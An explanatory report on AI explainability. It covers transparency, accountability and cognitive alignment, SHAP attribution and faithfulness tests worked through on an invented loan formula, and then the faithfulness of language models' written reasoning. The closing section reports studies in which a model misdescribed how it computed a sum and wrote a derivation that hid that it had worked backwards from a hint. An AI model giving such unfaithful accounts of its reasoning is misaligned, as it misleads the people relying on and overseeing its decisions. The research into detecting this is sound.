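# Transparency, accountability and cognitive alignment as dimensions of AI explainability

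## What transparency, accountability and cognitive alignment mean

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reached its output. The output may be a diagnosis, a credit decision, a paragraph of text or the path of a car, and the people who want explanations also vary. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) mention investigators of an autonomous vehicle crash, doctors learning how far to trust a diagnostic tool, and people who want to know why the authorities chose them for a tax audit. In their view, what counts as a good explanation depends on the harm or worry behind the request.

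In the 1970s, researchers were already studying how to explain expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, because the rules had become too complex for users to follow. Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of the field to 2016, when engineers needed tools for explaining neural networks, the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial users wanted AI in safety-critical equipment. Neural networks are harder to explain because they learn their internal rules from data, and a person who inspects one sees a mass of numbers with no evident meaning.

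People who call a system explainable may mean any of three things. Transparency is how clearly people can see the decision pathway, the sequence of factors and operations that leads from an input to an output. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. It depends on traceability, which means that an outsider can reconstruct the steps of a particular decision from records. Cognitive alignment is how well an explanation, or the reasoning behind it, suits the way its recipient thinks, so that they can understand it with the training and time they have.

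Transparency, accountability and cognitive alignment are a way to organize a scattered literature, though no standard sets out exactly these three dimensions. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles and tabulated more than thirty notions that researchers had tied to explainability. The table includes transparency, faithfulness, persuasiveness and "mental fit", a person's ability to grasp and evaluate a model. It does not include accountability, which suggests how far the technical and legal literatures have grown apart.

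### A refused loan

An invented case shows how the three come apart. A bank scores loan applications with this formula:

Score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 30 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

The bank approves an application that scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, one missed payment and three years in her job. She scores 20 − 30 + 6 = −4, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant, with an income of 44, 0.2 missed payments and six years in the job, scores 22 − 6 + 12 = 28. Real credit models use more inputs, and a neural network can't be written out in one line like this, but anyone can check a claim about this toy model by hand.

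Suppose the bank prints the formula on its website, so the whole method is public. The applicant then objects that she never missed a payment. If she is right, she should have scored 26 and got the loan. But the bank kept no record of the values it fed into the formula or the version in force that day, and no employee signed the refusal. The website gives what Beaudouin and colleagues call a global explanation, an account of how the algorithm works in general. The applicant needs what they call a local explanation, an account of one decision, and nobody can now supply it. The web page also does not help customers who cannot read a formula.

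Suppose instead that the bank buys the formula from a supplier who keeps it secret, and that it stores each input value, the time, the software version, the score, and the name of the officer who must answer complaints. The supplier's software writes this log in internal codes over several thousand lines. An auditor with the codebook could reconstruct the refusal step by step in a week, and the officer would have to defend it. The log is useless to the applicant and, in practice, to the officer, who sees −4 and a column of codes.

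A clerk might instead write the applicant a kind letter saying that she came close, that she is simply new in her job, and that she should apply again in a year or two. She understands this at once and knows what to do next, but the letter is false. She was 24 points short, and the bank refused her because of the missed payment. With two more years in the job she would score 0 and the bank would refuse her again. She would need fifteen years in the job to reach 20 if nothing else changed. The letter has plausibility, meaning that it convinces its reader, but it lacks faithfulness, meaning agreement with what the system did.

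*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the psychological literature on how people explain their own judgments and found those explanations largely unreliable. This is a reason for caution about using "explain it as a human would" as a standard for machines.

Official definitions also allow some untrue accounts. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Under an earlier draft, *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a reason can be a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, or a justification, which would be sufficient grounds for the decision, however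 the system reached it. A clerk who cites the old rule "never lend to anyone who has missed a payment" gives a justification. The rule is enough to refuse the applicant, but the bank's formula doesn't contain it. Someone with the same missed payment, the same three years and an income of 100 scores 26 and gets the loan. Under the draft, either kind of reason can make an explanation. The definition at the head of this section allows only a rationale, because it requires a true account of how the system reached its output.

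### Three kinds of evidence

The three failures occur in different places, so each has to be checked with different evidence. The letter can be checked by testing the system. Running the formula again with five years in the job instead of three shows that the clerk's advice was wrong. Researchers have developed this method into a family of faithfulness tests. Accountability can be checked from the records, by seeing whether a person who was not there can reconstruct last March's refusals and find whom the bank names as answerable. Cognitive alignment has to be tested with people. An experimenter might show applicants the letter, or a page of the log, and ask them to predict what the bank would decide on a slightly different application.

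In their survey of methods, Phillips and colleagues likewise separate tests of whether an explanation is understandable from tests of whether it is accurate. In the studies they report on understandability, people try to predict a model's output, complete a task using the explanation, or rate how hard the model is to follow. The accuracy studies they report don't involve human participants. In one study of image classifiers, researchers gradually deleted the pixels that an explanation had marked as most important and measured how much the classifier's score changed, with little change meaning that the explanation had marked the wrong pixels.

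Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Explainability in AI Alignment*, divide explainability into five dimensions and again propose a separate test for nearly every one. Intuitiveness would be the rate at which lay users correctly infer what an AI decision implies for them. Experts would judge whether the explanation helps in a compliance check. Veracity would be the share of inputs on which the explanation agrees with the model's real decision function. Actionability is whether a user or auditor can act on the explanation to change the result, and scalability concerns the resources needed to produce explanations for very large models. The paper is short and does not apply its tests to any method, so it offers possible measures but no evidence of how existing methods would perform. Its most useful observation is that the dimensions can conflict, since an explanation simple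 enough for a lay user may lack the detail an auditor needs, and simplifying it further can make it untrue.

The bank therefore cannot prove that its letters are true by showing that customers find them clear, and even a perfect archive would not show whether customers understand them.

### Which term contains which

Beaudouin and colleagues use the same words but relate them differently. They treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms and place both within transparency, which they define as opening information about the workings of a system to scrutiny. That information may be raw and incomprehensible, and explaining it means doing the extra work of making it intelligible. Transparency then contributes to traceability and auditability, which in turn serve the final goal of accountability. In the trio of transparency, accountability and cognitive alignment, by contrast, accountability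 is one part of explainability, alongside the other two.

Other schemes organize these concepts differently. In 2018, Waltl and Vogl classified transparency and interpretability as subcategories of explainability. In 2019, the European Commission treated transparency as the broader category, which included explainability, traceability and communication with stakeholders. Beaudouin and colleagues consider such differences important only as a sign that there is no consensus.

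The definition of "transparency" matters once a statute or contract requires it, because somebody has to decide whether a printed formula is enough or whether a bank, for example, must also keep logs and write intelligible letters. ISO/IEC complain of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and adopt explainability as the umbrella term so that their guidance can serve regulatory requirements under any of the competing labels. Definitions can also change within a single institution, as they did at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient for evaluating compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability to whether the output supports a meaningful decision. In NIST's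 *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, transparency answers "what happened" in the system, explainability answers "how" and interpretability "why". NIST is revising the framework, so the definitions may change again.

Two further schemes show that the grouping of these concepts depends on who is doing it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, places explainability, interpretability, traceability and reproducibility under transparency. It thus treats records as a technical matter, alongside the inner workings of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021), written from an engineer's standpoint, comes closest to the three dimensions in this report. It describes explainable AI as ordinary machine learning with explainability, transparency and accountability added, and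 it calls accountability the legal dimension, which European data protection law and questions of liability have made pressing.

The dispute already affects how banks organize their paperwork. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. The framework lists governance and accountability, documentation and auditability, and reporting and transparency as three separate components, and none of its components is called explainability (OCC, 2026). A bank that had filed all its efforts under "explainable AI" would have to reorganize those records before an examination.

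### NIST's four principles and a rival triad

Two schemes deserve a closer comparison, because each leaves out something that the trio includes and includes something that the trio leaves out.

Phillips and colleagues at NIST propose four principles for systems meant to be explainable. The explanation principle requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, but sets no standard for their quality. The meaningful principle requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. Explanation accuracy requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output, even if the output is wrong, so a bank can accurately explain a foolish decision to refuse a loan. Knowledge limits requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough. For example, a bird species classifier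 given a picture of an apple reports that it finds no bird.

Phillips and colleagues accept that understanding and accuracy conflict. A neuroscience professor, for example, explains a finding at length to a colleague but briefly to an undergraduate, and the brief version leaves out things that are true. They therefore let the measure of accuracy vary with the audience.

The rival triad is more recent and focuses on large language models, especially those that act as agents and pursue a task over many steps. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) present it as the TAXAL framework in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*. The cognitive dimension concerns how people understand an explanation, the functional dimension how they use it in practice, and the causal dimension how faithful it is to the model's actual behaviour. The framework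 starts from the recipient's role. Developers want the internal workings, auditors want logs and reproducible justifications, doctors want a clear rationale with its uncertainty indicated, and patients want plain language.

| The trio | Nearest NIST principle | Nearest TAXAL dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explanation accuracy | Causal |
| Accountability | None: a separate property of trustworthy AI | None: a result that the three dimensions support |
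| Cognitive alignment | Meaningful | Cognitive |
| No counterpart | Explanation; knowledge limits | Functional |

Transparency, accountability and cognitive alignment leave out a system's knowledge limits. For example, a school-leaver starting a job that pays 40 may never have borrowed, and so never missed a payment. The formula gives them 20 points and the bank approves. But they have zero missed payments only because they have no borrowing record. The bank could publish the formula, log the case and send the customer a true and readable letter without anyone noticing that the system was working outside the range where its answers mean much. Phillips and colleagues include a principle on knowledge limits, but they found little work on testing whether systems meet it.

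TAXAL's functional dimension adds usefulness. A letter telling the refused applicant about her missed payment would be faithful and clear, but she could do little with it because she cannot undo the missed payment. Under TAXAL, that is a weakness of the explanation. However, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use plausibility as the criterion for the cognitive dimension, and the clerk's false letter is plausible. They warn that plausible explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much, which is why they want all three dimensions together. The framework remains a proposal. Its grades for explanation techniques (high, medium, low) are illustrative, and its use cases are scenarios that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues constructed.

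The main practical difference between the frameworks is where they place accountability. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explanation as a means to accountability. They count the expense of creating and storing decision logs, and hold that explanations are socially useful only when total benefits exceed total costs. NIST lists accountability separately from its four principles, so a system can satisfy all four while nobody at the bank answers for its decisions. When accountability is a dimension of explainability alongside transparency and cognitive alignment, an explanation is incomplete if nobody keeps the records or answers for the decision, even if the formula is easy to understand.

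An engineer may object that this confuses a property of the system with a property of its owner. Two banks could run the same formula, one with records and a responsible officer and one without, and the first would count as more explainable on these three dimensions. The objection has some force, but the applicant wants an account of her own refusal, and nobody can give her a true one without the stored inputs. This is a good defence of traceability but a weaker one of the duty to answer, since a complete record could in principle give her a true account even if no officer ever faced a consequence for the decision. NIST's 2023 framework states that "Accountability presupposes transparency", but it does not claim the converse.

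## Transparency of a single prediction

People can't work through most neural networks by hand the way they can with the bank's formula. Developers who want to show how a model reaches a decision can build one that people can read, or they can keep an opaque model and add an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful to how the model made its prediction.

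### Models that people can read

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) splits transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, but no one can guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network will work on a new problem.

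The bank's formula has the first two properties. The arithmetic takes half a minute, and the −30 means each missed payment subtracts 30 points. Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the bank arrived at the weights, and a customer can't work that out from the formula.

Researchers usually approximate simulatability with a count, such as the number of rules in a list, the depth of a decision tree, or the number of inputs with a non-zero weight in a linear model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use such counts in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* because many aspects of readability depend on subjective judgment. They see no objective way to compare readability across different types of model, so they compare the models mainly by how well they predict. Different counts can also make the same model look more or less simple. A decision tree for loan applications, for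 example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each applicant follows only one branch. A full tree that is ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant answers only ten. A loan officer could explain one refusal in a minute and still have little idea how the bank treats other applicants. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

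He also denies that any type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules. Each may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision in their head. There is no fixed size at which a model becomes too large to follow, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) states that there is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability. Counts of a model's parts, such as weights or rules, remain a substitute for tests with people.

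A small model can also be opaque because its inputs are obscure. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree three questions deep that classifies images of digits from 784 raw pixel values. Anyone could apply it by hand, but it isn't clear why training chose those pixels. A tree that used features such as the number of corners roughly made sense to a reader but was much less accurate. The pixel tree is a counterexample to the claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that every simulatable model is also decomposable.

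Suppose the bank replaced "years in current job" with "component 7", a number that a supplier computes from two hundred account records. The formula would still fit on one line and the officer could still calculate the score, but she couldn't tell the applicant what component 7 was. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs like component 7 to perform as well as deep networks, which can work on raw data. Even familiar inputs can have misleading weights. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

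### How an attribution divides up a prediction

For a model that is too large to read, the usual post-hoc explanation is an attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It treats the inputs as players and divides the difference between one prediction and a baseline among them.

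In the loan case, the natural baseline is the average applicant, who scores 28. The refused applicant scores −4, so there are −32 points to divide. The calculation starts with the average applicant and changes the inputs to hers one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. It then repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the movements. As a formula, the contribution of input i is

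φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have average values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

For missed payments there are four such sets. Her missed payment lowers the score from 28 to 4 if nothing else has changed yet (weight 1/3), from 26 to 2 if only income has changed (weight 1/6), from 22 to −2 if only years in the job has changed (weight 1/6), and from 20 to −4 if both have changed (weight 1/3). The drop is 24 points every time, so the contribution is −24.

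The drop is constant because the formula only adds its terms. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models with independent inputs is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in thousands | 40 | 44 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −30 | −24 |
| Years in current job | 3 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
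| Total | | | | −32 |

The averaging makes a difference once inputs interact. A rival lender might give 6 penalty points for a missed payment and 9 for a low income combined with a short time in the job. It counts only the larger penalty and refuses anyone with 8 points or more. An applicant with all three problems has 9 points and is refused. If the problems are added one at a time to an applicant with none, the missed payment adds 6 points when it comes first or second and nothing when it comes last, so its average contribution is 4 points. Low income and short tenure contribute 2.5 each.

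Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of input contributions, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the contributions and the baseline output add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the result in detail.

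The theorem applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that this choice is often the most consequential one in a Shapley attribution. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with other people who have missed one payment, and their average income and tenure are the same as everyone else's. The baseline score is now 4. Her income still contributes −2 and her tenure −6, but the missed payment contributes nothing. Tenure is now the main reason for her score, so the clerk who blamed her new job can cite a number in support. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first explains why she scored below the typical applicant, and the second explains why she scored below people with the same credit history.

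The choice of baseline for an attribution method can have legal consequences. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice listing the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed attribution methods for generating these notices. A lender that can choose the baseline has some control over which reasons the notice lists.

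Limits on computing time can make a further approximation necessary. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of inputs, and with 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs for a general model. Beyond that, software samples some of the sets and estimates the rest, although decision trees have a faster exact method.

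### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

If an attribution correctly identifies an input as important, changing that input should change the model's output. The deletion test checks this by replacing inputs with baseline values, starting with the input that has the largest attribution, and recording the output after each replacement. Replacing one input at a time gives these results for the loan.

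| Input reset to the average | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | Refused |
| Income | −2 | Refused |
| Years in current job | 2 | Refused |
| Missed payments | 20 | Approved |

Resetting missed payments raises the score to the 20 points the bank requires, which reverses the refusal. Resetting income and tenure together gives a score of only 4. The test therefore supports the attribution of −24 but not the clerk's letter.

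The insertion test does the reverse, starting with the average applicant and putting in the refused applicant's values, again with the largest attribution first. Her missed payment lowers the score from 28 to 4, which is enough for a refusal. Her income and tenure together lower it only to 20, which the bank still approves. For images, researchers plot the model's output as they remove or add pixels and score the attribution by the area under the curve.

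In the rival lender's case, a correct Shapley value fails a deletion test. The missed payment has the largest contribution, 4 points out of 9, but removing it leaves the penalty at 9, and the lender still refuses. Removing the low income or the short tenure reduces the penalty to 6, and the lender approves. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over many partly changed versions of the applicant, whereas the refused customer usually wants to know what would have changed her own result.

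For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two related measures, which Shanklin and colleagues wrote as formulas. Let s(x) be the model's support for the outcome being explained, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation marks as important.

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's support for the outcome falls when the important inputs are removed. It also has low sufficiency, meaning that those inputs can sustain the outcome by themselves. In the original version, s is the probability of the predicted class, and testers delete words from the text.

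The same arithmetic works for the loan if we reverse the score's sign to measure support for refusal and replace deleted inputs with average values. Missed payments then have a comprehensiveness of 24 and a sufficiency of 8, and years in the job have 6 and 26. Missed payments are the better explanation by both measures. The measures must agree here because the formula only adds its terms, so each input's comprehensiveness and sufficiency always sum to the whole gap of 32.

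Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree when inputs interact. At the rival lender, the missed payment has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 3, while short tenure has 3 and 9. Tenure is therefore the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and the missed payment is better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the effect of random changes to the inputs is predicted by multiplying each change by that input's attribution. On the bank's formula, the weights 0.5, −30 and 2 would score a perfect zero. The contributions −2, −24 and −6 would not, because they are not effects per unit of change.

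The parameter-randomisation test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues, changes the model instead of the input. Testers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the attribution changes. If the bank's weights became 3, 1 and −4, the three contributions would change to −12, 0.8 and 12, so the Shapley method passes. A method that only listed how far each of the applicant's values was from the average would fail, because the list describes only the applicant and would be the same for both sets of weights.

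Sarpong and Commey recount that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two techniques for highlighting the parts of an image that a network responds to, failed this test. In a companion test, researchers train the model on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing true to learn, and again expect the attribution to change. Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, because an attribution can respond to the model and still describe it badly.

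### Where the tests break

The loan test compared the applicant with someone who had missed 0.2 payments, and no such person exists. The test's result could also change without any change to the applicant or the formula. If the bank's customers had missed 0.21 payments on average, resetting hers to that average would have given a score of 19.7, and the loan would still have been refused.

The bank's formula gives a sensible result even for 0.2 missed payments. A neural network may behave erratically when a tester blanks out half a photograph, because its training data contained no such images. A fall in its output may therefore reflect the strangeness of the picture more than the importance of the missing pixels. One remedy is to remove the supposedly important inputs from all the data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Sarpong and Commey consider this among the more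 defensible tests, but each measurement requires a full training run. It also tests a newly trained model, so it does little to explain the original model's decision to someone it refused.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much the choice of replacement for removed pixels affects the deletion test. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They then repeated the test with different replacements, including random noise, a single fixed value, and the average of the surrounding area. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement, so a developer could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

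Rankings from the insertion test were much steadier across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but for a bad reason. The test begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of its score came from images still far from anything in the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion test's score came from fairly ordinary images. Picard and colleagues also found that no existing replacement both removed the information in a region and left a realistic picture. They designed a new one, tailored to each model, that balances these two goals better.

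The study's most informative result concerns a linear model, where the effect of changing a pixel can be calculated exactly. If a tester sets each removed pixel to zero, the output changes by the pixel's weight times its value, so the deletion test favours methods that rank pixels by that product. If the tester adds random noise of the same average size to each pixel, the expected change depends on the weight alone, so the test favours different methods. The instability therefore doesn't come only from the complexity of neural networks. The study is evidence about the tests and doesn't establish which attribution method is most faithful.

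Correlated inputs cause another problem. When an input is unknown, a method can fill in its overall average or estimate it from the known inputs. Suppose the bank holds each applicant's age but its formula ignores age, and people of this applicant's age have spent four years in their jobs on average. With the second approach, learning her age first would lower her expected score from 28 to 24, while learning it after her tenure would change nothing. Averaged over the orders, age gets −2 and tenure gets −4, so the refusal appears to rest partly on age even though the formula never uses it.

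Filling in the overall average avoids this, since age then gets zero, but it creates combinations that may never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. A lender worried about discrimination can use the overall average to test whether the formula uses age, and the other approach to test whether an applicant's age helps to predict her score.

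With so many choices to make, methods unsurprisingly disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction, the median correlation between their rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two methods can disagree without either being in error. For example, the function 1 − e^(−5x) climbs steeply from zero and then levels off. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that compares the two points attributes the whole rise to x. At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, so a method that uses the slope assigns x little importance.

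Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only when the methods share a baseline and their other settings. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a published attribution. Shanklin and colleagues ask what could justify those assumptions. They examine the procedure one US bank proposed for choosing the reasons in its refusal notices, and find that the rules and purposes of disclosure support some of its choices but do not settle others. A fully documented baseline can still be the wrong one for a refused applicant's question, so justification matters more to her than reporting.

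*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a language model. The study compared SHAP's attributions with what happened when the experimenters changed the features directly, and found only weak agreement. For the importance of a feature, the correlation was about 0.26 for a linear model and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, the linear model's own weights were a better guide than SHAP's attributions for that model. The weights had a correlation of 0.41, while SHAP's was −0.05, which is effectively zero.

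*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests why existing attribution methods struggle. It defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model was trained on such changes. Gradient-based methods fail the first condition because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while people care about large ones. Methods that remove parts of the input fail the second. The paper proposes training the model on inputs with parts missing, so that removing parts later is a fair test, but a bank that buys a finished model can't do this.

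### Should the bank use a readable model instead?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The person affected can't tell whether their case is one of the errors. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a lender's.

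Even Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They argue for adding explanations because complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Lipton likewise sees an advantage in post-hoc methods because they can interpret an opaque model without reducing its performance. He warns that a hospital might use a transparent model to win its doctors' trust and give patients worse care as a result.

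An attribution is also meant to show less than Rudin's argument assumes. The −24 for missed payments explains one prediction relative to one baseline, and it need not match the bank's formula elsewhere. It is exact for that prediction and baseline, but people sometimes apply it more widely. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) supports Rudin's worry, arguing that most available methods are at best locally reliable and globally misleading. Yet it recommends better post-hoc methods that let people question an explanation and contest the decision.

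Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, which varies with the task. Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, which are more like loan decisions, no method was consistently best. Models designed to be very small also took much longer to train.

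This is useful to a bank that has already decided on a readable model, but the study compared only readable models, so it can't show what the bank would lose by giving up an opaque one. Billa and colleagues cite work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, though that work covered only one family of models. Credit scoring has a long history of readable models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-rating company, trained its models with logistic regression, a simple linear method, and gave interpretability as a reason.

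In lending, Rudin has the stronger case for using readable models. The inputs are few and meaningful, the bank can test a readable model on its own past loans before it buys an opaque one, and a refused customer has a lot to lose from a wrong explanation. Her case is weaker for photographs and free text. Even a short model over raw pixels, such as a three-question tree, is unreadable. For such inputs, the practical choice is often between an imperfect post-hoc explanation and no explanation.

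Even with a readable model, the bank would still have to work out which reasons to give in its letters. The one-line formula does not identify the main reason for the refusal. The missed payment was named as the main reason because the applicant was compared with an average customer. Comparing her with other people who had missed a payment put her short tenure first. With the formula, she could at least check the arithmetic and object to the comparison.

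## Transparency of a language model's written reasoning

The bank's formula takes three numbers, so it can't use a letter explaining why the applicant paid late. A language model can read the letter, but the model is far too large for a person to follow. However, many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users can ask a model to think step by step, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length.

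For the refused applicant, a model might write that half of 40 is 20, that one missed payment subtracts 30, that three years in the job add 6, and that the result, −4, is below the required 20, so the bank should refuse. This looks like a decision pathway because the steps come in order, an ordinary reader can check them, and the last one leads to the answer. The text can also affect the decision, which an attribution added afterwards cannot. A language model produces its output one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the −4 is available when the model writes "refuse".

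But the model still has access to the applicant's letter. It may arrive at a refusal from the tone of the letter, or from the missed payment alone, and then produce arithmetic that fits. A reader would see the same text whether or not the arithmetic led to the refusal.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must be causally relevant, so that changing it would change the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, not on a motive the text omits. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical factor but not necessarily every internal calculation. It should also be sound, meaning logically or legally correct. Soundness is hard to reconcile with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason wrongly, in which case a faithful account would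 contain the error, yet they still call the four conditions jointly necessary. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy avoids this difficulty because an explanation of a foolish refusal can still be accurate.

A tester could check whether the reasoning in the loan text affects the model's decision by changing "takes away 30" to "takes away 0", so that the total becomes 26, and letting the model continue. If the model still writes "refuse", the written arithmetic probably didn't affect the decision.

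### Comparing the text with the computation

Researchers can trace the activity inside a network to find out what it did. They break that activity into features, which they label by looking at the inputs that trigger them. They then estimate how strongly each feature drives later features and the final answer, and draw the strongest connections as an attribution graph. The graph is a hypothesis about the computation, which researchers can test by suppressing a feature, or replacing its activity with activity from a different input, and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

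In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined features that calculate with others that work like a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When Lindsey's team asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This school method gives the right total, but the description left out the lookup features in the trace.

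The model gave this description after its answer, so the case shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not that text written before an answer has no effect. Another trace by Lindsey and colleagues is more relevant to chains of thought. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation of several steps that ended in 4. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

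Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the fact that a network runs many calculations in parallel, while a text presents a single line of steps and so can leave out calculations that influenced the answer. They accept that the evidence, much of which comes from smaller models, may not carry over perfectly to larger ones.

Tests that edit a model's written reasoning are also hard to interpret because a network can have parallel routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lanham and colleagues in which a model still answered that √144 is 12 after the experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that the step had little effect. But when researchers block one route through a network, another can take over, so the step may have contributed to the original answer even if the model could manage without it. An edited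 chain of thought may also be unlike anything the model would normally write. Deletion tests that blank out parts of photographs have the same problem.

Tracing requires access to the network's internals, so a bank that rents a model from a supplier could usually examine only the model's text. The more detailed tracing methods also need so much computing that they scale poorly to the largest models.

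### The hint test

Most of the evidence about faithfulness comes from a test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the change. The faithfulness rate is the fraction of these changed answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

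In the bank's case, a tester could take an application that the model approves and add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model then refuses, and its reasoning covers only the applicant's short time in the job, the applicant would get a readable account that leaves out the deciding factor.

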